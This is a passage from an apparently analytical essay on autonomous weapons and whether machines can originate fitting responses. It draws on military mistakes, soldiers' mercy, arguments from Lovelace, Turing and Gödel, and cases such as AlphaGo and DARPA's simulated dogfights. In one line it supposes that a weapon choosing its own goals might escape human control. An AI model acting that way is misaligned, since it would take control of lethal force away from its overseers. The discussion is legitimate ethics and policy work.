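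On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's combat system recorded it climbing.

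The captain had authority, a trained crew and one of the best radar systems in the world, but he had little time and was already in a gun battle. Heller cites an analysis by Chien Wen Chia, which concludes that the captain ignored the possibility that the aircraft was civilian because he had tentatively decided it was hostile, even though crew members raised the possibility more than once. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, who was not in the fight, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

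Petrov was right to distrust his instruments, but the *Vincennes* crew misread instruments that were correct. Both had to decide which of several conflicting signs to believe, and neither could have relied on a general policy of trusting people over machines. The alarm surprised Petrov, whereas the *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and read the signs accordingly.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The fighter pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them by eye and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks that changed their outline, and their transponders were not set to the code the fighters were checking. Controllers in a radar aircraft knew that friendly helicopters were operating in the area but did not stop the attack.

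Scott Snook, a former army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), attributed it largely to "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. The procedures required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had become used to flying in earlier because they had to for their work, and this had caused no trouble. The fighter pilots believed they were the first aircraft in that day, so they thought any helicopter they met was likely to be an enemy.

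This disaster is a reason not to always prefer flexible people to rigid rules. The helicopter crews had adapted sensibly to their own work, but the fighter pilots were relying on a rule that the crews no longer followed. Rules exist partly so that others can predict what people will do. A weapon that adapted on its own would create the same risk for everyone who had expected it to follow its instructions.

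### Declining a lawful shot

Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew had to judge whether a threat was real. A soldier can also know that the man in his sights is a lawful target and still not shoot. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories, now known as the "naked soldier" cases. One comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man ran along the top of an enemy trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at fascists, and a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature".

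Another of Walzer's stories took place at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead. Like the warning pass over the villagers' vehicle, this was a third option besides killing and doing nothing. Their sergeant objected that they should have killed the man, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

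Hugh Thompson's refusal put him in more danger. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson, who was flying a small scout helicopter overhead, landed between a group of soldiers and the villagers they were approaching. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, persuaded the people to come out of their shelter, and called in larger helicopters to fly them to safety. He then reported the killings.

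Thompson was enforcing the law, which plainly forbade the massacre, so the rules had not run out. He did depart from a soldier's ordinary loyalty to his own side, and no manual described using a helicopter as a barrier. The episode is also evidence against relying on human conscience, because many men on the ground took part in the killing or watched it, and very few tried to stop it.

Some philosophers and lawyers think the mere ability to refuse is valuable. Alex Leveringhaus argues in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that an autonomous weapon lacks "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier can put down his gun because he pities the enemy, and Leveringhaus thinks people at war need this freedom to keep their humanity. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, likewise worried that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to decide that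 a lawful attack was still wrong.

Kalpouzos (2020) argues in *Double Elevation* that war as a legal institution depends on "the survival of a soldier's individual sense of humanity" while the soldier is risking his life for the group. Individual criminal liability depends on it too, because it makes no sense to punish a soldier who could not have judged for himself. But Kalpouzos also calls this assumption a fiction. The law may need to treat soldiers as people who could refuse, even without evidence that they often do.

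Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make the most careful version of the argument in *Programmed to Obey*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But they point out that these laws permit attacks on legitimate targets and never require them, so soldiers and their commanders can always decline to attack, whether out of pity, on principle or through "sheer whim". A weapon that strikes everything its criteria allow removes that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that it could use "the full extent of permissible force" against every lawful target.

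They also think it offends human dignity, which they say includes the sense that no one's future is already decided. The soldier can no longer refuse to attack, so the person under attack can't hope for a refusal. They conclude that a person must be able to intervene in the decision to attack while the attack is under way.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge two limits to their argument. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that might outweigh the value of choice. The argument would also be weaker if engineers built a weapon that sometimes held back where the law allowed it to fire, although that restraint would still follow a program. This second limit matters more than they suggest, because a commander can already instruct a weapon to spare whole classes of lawful targets, as rules of engagement often instruct soldiers to do.

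The remaining consideration is dignity. Suppose a weapon spared one lawful target in every hundred at random. Nobody's fate would be settled in advance, and the person in its sights could hope, but it is hard to believe that he would be treated with any more respect than if it spared no one. People seem to want someone to have considered him and to have been capable of seeing a reason to spare him. That again requires compassion and judgement, which Shany and Shereshevsky had hoped their argument would not need.

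They also require very little for someone to count as having a choice. Their objection does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer can formally refuse, even if he nearly always agrees. By that standard, an operator who sees only the words "armoured vehicle" and a button has kept his agency. Roff and Moyes would deny that he has real control, and he would be no more likely to save the villagers.

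The villagers might also need mercy because the law may not protect them. Replying to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) writes that forces may attack a tank even while it is carrying wounded people, subject to proportionality. The villagers have a stronger claim to protection, since their vehicle no longer belongs to a fighting force. But if a lawyer judged the vehicle by its visible features, an attack on it could be lawful, and then only someone's decision to hold back would protect the people inside.

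Restraint may also need practice. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that military virtues are habits soldiers acquire by repetition, and that delegating force to machines would weaken these habits, which he calls moral deskilling. This fits what Klein and Kahneman say about expertise, since an officer who spends ten years approving a machine's choices only gets practice in approving them. If Güneysu is right, an army could keep people formally in charge and still lose the capacity for restraint that was the reason for keeping them there.

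### The soldier as he is

Heller's main objection to these arguments is that they compare machines with an idealized soldier. In an example he takes from Human Rights Watch, a soldier meets a frightened mother and her two boys, who are playing with toy guns. A person could understand her fear and hold fire, and Heller agrees that a machine might fail to do so. But he asks readers to picture the soldier realistically, as a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, recently saw a friend die, and is in the middle of a noisy and dangerous battle. The boys are fifteen. The soldier has to read the mother's face correctly, understand the game and stop himself from firing, and he could fail at any of these steps.

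Heller supports this with a large body of psychological research. Some of the most relevant findings concern the decision to shoot:

- Anxious police officers in one experiment made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calm ones, and shot about one surrendering suspect in five.
- In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
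- Students who held a gun were more likely than students who held a ball to think that a man in a picture was armed.
- Army Rangers and Navy SEALs under simulated combat stress showed larger mental impairments than alcohol intoxication produces.

Experience did not always help. In one simulation, naval officers judged whether approaching aircraft were a threat. The order in which the evidence arrived strongly affected their judgements, and they recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This is a serious problem for any reply to Heller that relies on Klein. It is less surprising given the requirements Klein set out with Kahneman, because naval officers get very little feedback on whether an aircraft they judged hostile really was.

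Heller is also pessimistic about fixing these biases by training. Reviews for the American and Canadian armed forces found that warning people about their biases or telling them to think harder did little, and that slower methods of reasoning are impractical in a firefight. But the evidence is more mixed than he allows. In a 2002 experiment by Joshua Correll and colleagues, people mistakenly shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. Heller describes this as a study of police officers, but the participants were students and other civilians. When Correll's group tested police officers in 2007, the officers' decisions to shoot showed less racial bias than civilians' decisions did, which suggests that some training helps.

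Heller also argues that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. He adds that compassion rarely prevents lawful killing either, since about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. He also argues that mercy is not always good. The German at Anzio may have gone on to kill prisoners, and an army whose soldiers regularly spared the enemy would lose, which is a bad result if it is defending its country. Leveringhaus accepts that pity would be wrong towards a militia on its way to commit a massacre.

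Heller adds that compassion hardly matters in modern war because most killing takes place at a distance, and that even drone operators see people as little more than smudges on a screen. The surrender near Bakhmut is evidence against this. The operators' small quadcopter flew low enough for them to see Anitin plead. Their distance probably helped too, because he couldn't endanger them and they could take their time. Cheap drones have made some remote killing more intimate than Heller assumed in 2023, though they have also made it far more common.

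In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller that their argument concerns "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law", so it does not depend on soldiers being perfect. They argue that people wrote the laws of war for people, with human abilities and weaknesses in mind, and that these laws do not suit a machine that cannot understand human situations. Heller answers that this leaves out the people the law is supposed to protect. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, he sees no moral reason to prefer the soldiers.

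Heller treats the question as an empirical one that must be answered separately for each type of combat, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He expects machines to outperform people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but says this may take decades or never happen in close fighting in dense cities. That is a large concession, because crowded streets are where a weapon is most likely to encounter a civilian ambulance that looks like a target.

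Heller's evidence is also less directly relevant to unforeseen situations than to ordinary ones. Most of the experiments asked people to classify something quickly under stress, for example as a gun or a wallet, or as a friend or an enemy. They show that a frightened person with half a second to decide is a poor safeguard. They do not test whether someone with a few minutes, clear information and no fear for his own life can see that an order has stopped making sense, as Petrov and the drone operators did. They also do not compare people with machines in situations that neither had prepared for.

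Heller proposes moving the human decision earlier. The people who program and activate a weapon can think more slowly and calmly than a soldier in a firefight, and can certify the weapon for the missions it can handle. They could prevent many foreseeable mistakes this way, but they must decide before the munition meets the villagers' vehicle, without knowing that the vehicle will be there.

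## Can a machine that runs on rules originate anything?

If people must decide before the munition encounters the villagers' vehicle, what happens in that encounter depends on the munition. The fourth premise of the argument for human control is that no machine can find a new and fitting response at that point. The failures of existing weapons give this premise some support, but a later weapon might do better. Several thinkers have therefore argued for the stronger claim that a machine running a program could never originate anything, however good the program.

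### Lovelace's objection

The oldest of these arguments dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

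She still thought the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. She also saw that people could run the engine on formulas invented at random and get results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she doubted these would be much use. So she accepted that the engine's results could be new to people, but denied that the new ideas came from the engine.

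As an argument against machines, her objection must assume that a machine does only what its program orders, and that whoever wrote the program already knew how to do everything it orders. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave several replies of varying strength. He argued that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. This makes people and machines look alike but does not show that either originates anything. He also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly, but surprise alone proves little, since dice also surprise people.

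Turing had a better reason for mentioning surprise. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but after centuries of play people are still discovering their consequences. Someone can likewise write every line of a program without knowing what it will do, so the second premise is false.

The premise is even less plausible for machines that learn. Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also explained how learning could change a machine's rules even if those rules fix how it will react to anything. In his account, learning changes only the more temporary rules, while the basic rules of operation stay the same.

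Lovelace's objection is partly right, because people do supply the program, the training and the goal. But parents and instructors also shape a soldier, and nobody concludes that the soldier's ideas in battle are theirs. Similarly, if a munition made a warning pass that nobody had told it to make, its builders would have helped cause the pass without having thought of it.

### Exact laws without a list of rules

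Turing also discussed what he called the argument from informality of behaviour, which is close to the idea that people can act beyond rules and machines cannot. According to this argument, if each person had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, people would be no better than machines. But there is no such set of rules, so people are not machines.

Turing agreed that nobody could write such a set of rules. His example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later. The conclusion still does not follow, because something without rules of conduct may still be a machine, just as an animal that is not a Labrador may still be a dog.

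Turing thought people missed this error because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. The argument is more logical if it is about laws of behaviour, but nobody can show that people lack such laws. Turing had written a small program that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one, although the program obeyed exact laws.

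A system can therefore follow exact laws at one level without following a list of rules for its behaviour. For example, a program that has learned to recognise cats does rule-based arithmetic, but it doesn't identify cats by going through a list of rules. Knowing that its arithmetic follows rules tells us very little about which situations it can handle.

The munition in the armoured-vehicle case follows a rule of conduct only because its designers gave it one. They could replace the instruction to strike with something more flexible, but they might have good reasons not to because, as Turing noted, learned processes never give completely certain results.

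The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus long criticized artificial intelligence on the grounds that skill is not rule-following. He first made his case in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He later studied how people acquire skills with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, in research the US Air Force funded to improve pilot training. In their account, a beginning driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule.

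The brothers thought experts had stopped using the beginner's rules altogether, rather than simply applying them faster. To test this, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was not consciously working through rules, though he may have been using unconscious ones. The result also fits Klein's finding that fire commanders mostly recognised what to do without comparing options.

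Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts do not follow rules and that computers can do nothing else. This was a strong objection to the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers interviewed experts and wrote down their knowledge as rules. But it depends on treating laws of behaviour as rules of conduct, so it does not apply to learned systems. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised this when neural networks revived in the 1980s, and Hubert changed his objection. He now argued that a network would generalise sensibly to new cases only if it shared enough of people's needs, bodies and experience to classify the same things as similar.

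Dreyfus illustrated this later objection in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) with a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first photographs but failed on later ones, because the first pictures with tanks had been taken in different light from those without, and it had learned to detect the light. Nobody has traced the original experiment, and it may never have happened. A network really can learn the wrong feature, but testing can reveal the mistake. The objection is a reason to distrust a weapon that relies on a trained network until it has been tested in varied conditions, but it does not prove that every such weapon must fail.

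### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Even if a machine need not follow rules of conduct, a critic can argue that the exact laws governing it limit what it can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed starting assumptions and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

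Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that can handle simple arithmetic, a formula G that in effect states that G cannot be proved in F. If F proved G, G would be false, and F would have proved something false about arithmetic. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to the mind:

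1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

If he was right, no computer could match all human mental abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. Critics attack the third step most often. People can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, they must know that F is consistent. They may know this for a simple textbook system, but a system that modelled everything a human mathematician believes would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure it was consistent. Krajewski (2020) argues that a genuine lesson of Gödel's work is that people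 cannot prove their own consistency.

In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas replied that anyone who claims a particular machine models the mind must vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. Once they do, they know that its Gödel formula is true, although the machine cannot prove it. But someone can believe that the mind is a machine without knowing which one, and so without vouching for any machine's consistency. People also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, and a machine could presumably do the same.

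According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested that giving up consistency was the obvious way to avoid the theorem's consequences. The paper argues that this does not work in general, and concludes that if human reasoning is computable, it has an absolute limit. This does not help Lucas, because it allows people and machines to be limited in the same way.

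The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in the 1990s. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes his version, in which a mathematician supposes that she is the system F. She then sees that a certain Gödel formula is true, although F cannot prove it even with that supposition added, and concludes that she is not F. This conclusion depends on her being entitled to trust all her own reasoning, which is the point in dispute. Krajewski thinks Penrose relied on an unstated premise, and the logician Peter Koellner doubts that the argument's problems can be resolved.

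Turing had also pointed out that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted them all, since another machine may be able to prove the first one's formula. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas's paper of the same name, compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Most philosophers and logicians remain unconvinced by Lucas and Penrose but disagree about where the mistake lies, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019).

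Even a successful version of the argument from Gödel's theorem would matter little for weapons, because it would show only that people can recognise certain truths of arithmetic that a given machine cannot prove. Soldiers do not prove theorems to recognise that an armoured vehicle is serving as an ambulance, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a machine from recognising this.

### A test that depends on ignorance

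The Lovelace Test turns Lovelace's objection into a definition. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed it as an alternative to Turing's own test, in which a machine passes if it can convince people in conversation that it is human. They thought that test rewarded trickery. In their version, a machine A that a person H designed passes if it meets three conditions:

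- A produces some output.
- A can repeat the process that produced it, so the output is not a fluke of the hardware.
- H, or anyone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced it.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version of the third condition, in which H must fail to explain the output by appeal to the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. The second condition rules out lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (tra38, 2015) quotes an example from the original paper, in which a factory robot fixes a spare tyre to a car's bumper by mistake and designers take this as the start of a new kind of car. The robot deserves no credit for having "originated a new auto".

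AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go and beat one of the world's best players in 2016, shows the difficulty with the third condition. Its engineers can explain any of its moves in the sense that they know how they built and trained it and can trace every calculation. If that counts as an explanation, no program can pass. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports this criticism and notes that it also applies to learning systems, since someone could work out what data would lead to the output. But if an explanation must give reasons that a person can follow for one move over another, the engineers often cannot give one. AlphaGo then passes, but so do many programs that use a neural network for routine tasks such as sorting parcels.

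Bringsjord discussed AlphaGo in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He admitted that learned systems are black boxes and so seem to meet one of his conditions. But he excluded AlphaGo because Go is mathematically simple, and a known method would play it perfectly given enough time. A machine that wrote a good novel would impress him, because nobody has an algorithm for that. This adds a requirement that is not in the definition. Language models now write fiction on request, and the three conditions don't include a way to judge whether any of it is good enough.

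The test also makes creativity depend on how much the designer knows. If researchers later worked out how a network had chosen a move, the machine would no longer count as creative, even though it had not changed. A weapon that passed the test would do things its designer could not explain, and the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot sufficiently explain.

Riedl's replacement test avoids this problem. A human judge asks the machine for a story or other type of work that meets set constraints. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that an average person could meet the request. The judge adds one constraint each round until the machine fails, and its score depends on how far it gets, averaged over many judges. An army could use the same method to test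 how well a machine finds new ways to carry out a task under conditions its builders did not prepare for. But the judge always sets the task, so a high score would not show that the machine could recognise a task it should not carry out.

### A case for uncreative weapons

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, accepts the Lovelace Test and thinks that no machine has passed it. He writes in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that surprising outputs do not count because they always result from the programming. In Mind Matters' *Calvin and Hobbes Explain Why AI Will Never Rule the Battlefield*, he argues that military command needs creativity. One of his examples is Hannibal, who surprised Rome in 218 BC by taking an army with elephants over the Alps. Marks says that AI can advise commanders but will never be in charge in the most extreme cases.

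Marks nevertheless supports autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), he argues that the American military must keep developing lethal AI because its rivals will do so anyway. The two views are compatible, because if command needs creativity and many weapons do not, an army can keep people in command and still give narrow tasks to machines. Someone can therefore accept that machines cannot be creative without concluding that people must control every use of force.

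A weapon can be unsafe without being creative. Marks is reassured that computers do what people program or train them to do, but the munition that strikes the villagers' vehicle does exactly that. It has no bug and shows no originality, and its behaviour is only as good as its programmers' foresight.

Marks's examples of creativity, such as Hannibal's march, are also mostly about inventing ways to achieve a goal. The villagers need the munition to recognise when its rules do not fit the situation, and the Lovelace Test does not distinguish that ability from inventiveness.

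### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a more recent argument from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent with goals. An engine block belongs in a car, but a person can also use it as a paperweight, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, a person who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that it will open a coconut.

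They then argue that an algorithm can work only with the categories its designers gave it, explicitly or by implication. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways but can never find a property outside them. They compare this to building with Lego, where the bricks allow a vast but fixed set of combinations until someone brings tape and a cutter. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", meaning they cannot improvise a solution from whatever is at hand.

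They think giving the algorithm a body does not help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners, and also that the block can move to the left. It has no way to know that only the first discovery matters, and since it may need several such steps, it cannot tell whether it is getting closer to opening the coconuts. They argue that nothing matters to an algorithm, but that organisms can make these judgments because they constantly build and repair themselves, and therefore have needs that make things matter to them.

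The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can list the uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a short set of grammatical rules can generate endless new ones. A program that represents shape, weight and hardness could work out that an engine block would crack a nut, even if nobody had programmed in anything about engine blocks.

Roli and colleagues would reply that such a use was already implicit in the program, so finding it does not count as discovery. But if everything implicit in a system's starting equipment counts as old, people never discover anything either. A digital camera has a fixed number of pixels, so every picture it could take belongs to a set that its makers fixed in advance, including pictures of every possible use of an engine block. The human eye also has a limited number of receptors, so the images it can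 form are limited in the same way.

Learned systems make the objection stronger. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), though not written as a reply to Roli and colleagues, argues that systems which combine learning with search and feedback can explore possibilities that are rare in the human record or hard for people to search unaided. One of its examples is AlphaGo, which trained by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is much easier than a battlefield, but AlphaGo shows that a fixed program can find strategies its designers did not supply.

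Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions arise from its own internal history. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are such a history. The objection seems right on this point, since the weights record what happened to the system and affect everything it does later. But the weights do not give the system needs, and Roli and colleagues could rely on that difference from organisms instead.

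They answer several objections. One is that deep learning finds new patterns without instructions, and they reply that designers still choose the measure of success. Another is that programs surprise people, and they reply that a person who fails to predict a result may only lack the computing power to deduce it. Their argument covers only ordinary computation, and they accept that it might not apply to future machines built from living cells. The most serious objection they consider is that people might be unable to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a real agent by watching it. They admit that their argument might then have no practical importance, and defend it mainly as a better explanation of how organisms work.

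That is a large concession for the control of weapons, where behaviour is what matters. Roli and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that no computer, even in principle, could reproduce everything an organism does, but they offer no experiment that shows this.

Their point about goals is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops it, arguing that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, while algorithms cannot. In July 2026, Jaeger still held that judging which problems are worth solving separates organisms from AI (Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026). Machines do have difficulty working out what is relevant without checking everything, which is known as the frame problem. But to spare the villagers, a munition would need enough information about its commander's purpose to determine that striking this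 vehicle would not serve it, and it would not need goals of its own to do that.

A weapon that chose its own goals would be worse, and no commander should want one. Roli and colleagues think only organisms have this kind of freedom, but they observe that a machine with it would by definition not share people's interests and might escape their control.

### Zeng's ten requirements

The arguments so far do not agree on what a machine would have to do to be creative. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, proposes conditions that do not depend on any particular technology or on consciousness. Zeng argues that a creative machine must take part in a repeated process of noticing what is wrong, changing something, watching what happens and looking again. Producing new and useful outputs is not enough, in Zeng's view, because a system can do so without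 understanding the situation in which they matter.

Zeng divides this into ten requirements. The machine must represent its surroundings, attend to a limited part of them, identify a problem there, intervene, observe the consequences and update what it knows. It must also be able to change what it attends to, build larger results from small steps, take values into account and support a shared life with people. Zeng treats these as necessary conditions that a machine can meet to different degrees, and says meeting them superficially would not guarantee creativity.

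Two of the requirements fit the armoured-vehicle case better than the Lovelace Test does. The machine must find problems for itself, not only receive them as tasks, and it must be able to change its view of what is relevant. A munition that met both could stop matching the vehicle's shape against a profile and start paying attention to the people on it. Zeng regards this ability to change what counts as relevant as the main difference between creativity and routine optimisation.

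The requirement about values is less convincing. People have invented cruel weapons and clever frauds, and it would be odd to call these uncreative because they were wrong. Zeng seems to recognise this when warning that a creative machine without such values "may be powerful but dangerous", which implies that such a machine could exist. It is better to treat good values as something a creative weapon should have than as part of what makes it creative. Otherwise, people might take proof that a weapon was creative as proof that it was safe.

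Observing consequences is a more practical problem, because many loitering munitions destroy themselves when they strike and so cannot learn from the act with the worst consequences. A munition that made a low pass over the villagers' vehicle would remain intact, so it could observe how the people on board responded and still decide not to attack.

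## Have machines found solutions nobody gave them?

Machines have repeatedly found good solutions that nobody gave them. The best-documented cases come from board games, simulated evolution, air combat and mathematics. These cases are strong evidence against the premise that machines cannot produce anything new and fitting, at least when people set the goal and the machine has to find a way to reach it.

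### Move 37 and a robot on its elbows

The most famous case is AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo had learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it looked ahead through promising continuations and estimated its chances of winning from each. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally believed gave away too much territory. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

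Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, reports that AlphaGo estimated the odds of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because looking ahead favoured it, so the program was not imitating its human examples. In the fourth game, Lee played a move, the 78th, that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely. AlphaGo replied badly and lost.

Other programs have also surprised experts. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot, and a professional StarCraft II player said that DeepMind's AlphaStar used strategies he had never thought of. Scharre adds that such programs often played badly after small changes to a game.

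Researchers had seen similar surprises long before AlphaGo. In digital evolution, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores them, copies the best with small random changes and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments. In one, researchers wanted a simulated six-legged robot to have a gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. One combination required it to walk without its feet touching the ground, which they assumed was impossible. The computer found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

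Random changes and a score were enough to find a solution that was new to the researchers and did what they had asked, although nothing in that process understood legs or walking. A machine can therefore invent a way to reach a goal without understanding, but it may still need understanding to recognise misfit.

### Five fights in a simulator

The best-known military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft. On 20 August 2020, the winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

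Heron's program won all five fights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the score as 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the contest, gives the same score and describes a set of five engagements. Scharre mistakenly gives the score as 15–0.

Heron trained its program, Falco, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties and learns to favour the actions that earn more reward. At the first trial, in November 2019, the competing programs could barely fly. In *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article about the contest, Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, describes about five weeks of training and billions of simulated dogfights. Falco fought a league of 102 programs with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling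 the aircraft. This variety was meant to keep Falco from learning to beat only one style of flying.

Heron also set Falco to adjust its controls about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to adjust theirs about fifty times. The lower rate forced Falco to fly a smoother path, which helped it aim by keeping its nose steadily on the target.

Falco's main tactic was to turn towards its opponent immediately and fire head-on as the two aircraft approached each other. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict head-on gun attacks. According to Scharre, nobody programmed Falco to fight this way.

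The tactic was new to Falco, which makes it an invention in one of Boden's two senses. People must already have thought of head-on gun attacks, because they had restricted them. Falco discovered that, with aim as precise as its own, the attack worked nearly every time in the simulator. Banger said his training had left him uncomfortable with such close passes, and that the program exploited this.

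Whether the tactic was also fitting depends on what the simulator left out:

- **Uncertainty.** Falco always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which no pilot does in combat.
- **The body.** Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so he did not feel the forces of hard turns, but he also lacked a real cockpit.
- **The gun.** An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long. Falco never had to learn when to pull a trigger.
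- **The setting.** Each fight involved two aircraft armed only with guns, with no missiles and no other aircraft to protect or avoid.

The distance rule also protects pilots in combat, who may fly into the wreckage of an aircraft they destroy at very close range. Five simulated wins are little evidence about that risk. C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) reports another weakness. According to Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the trials, Heron's program often made the basic error of turning away from its opponent, and recovered through its superior aim.

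The tactic was also risky. Against other programs, Heron's recorded 213 kills and was destroyed 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A commander might accept those odds for a cheap uncrewed aircraft but not for one with a pilot aboard, so whether the tactic is a good solution could depend on the aircraft.

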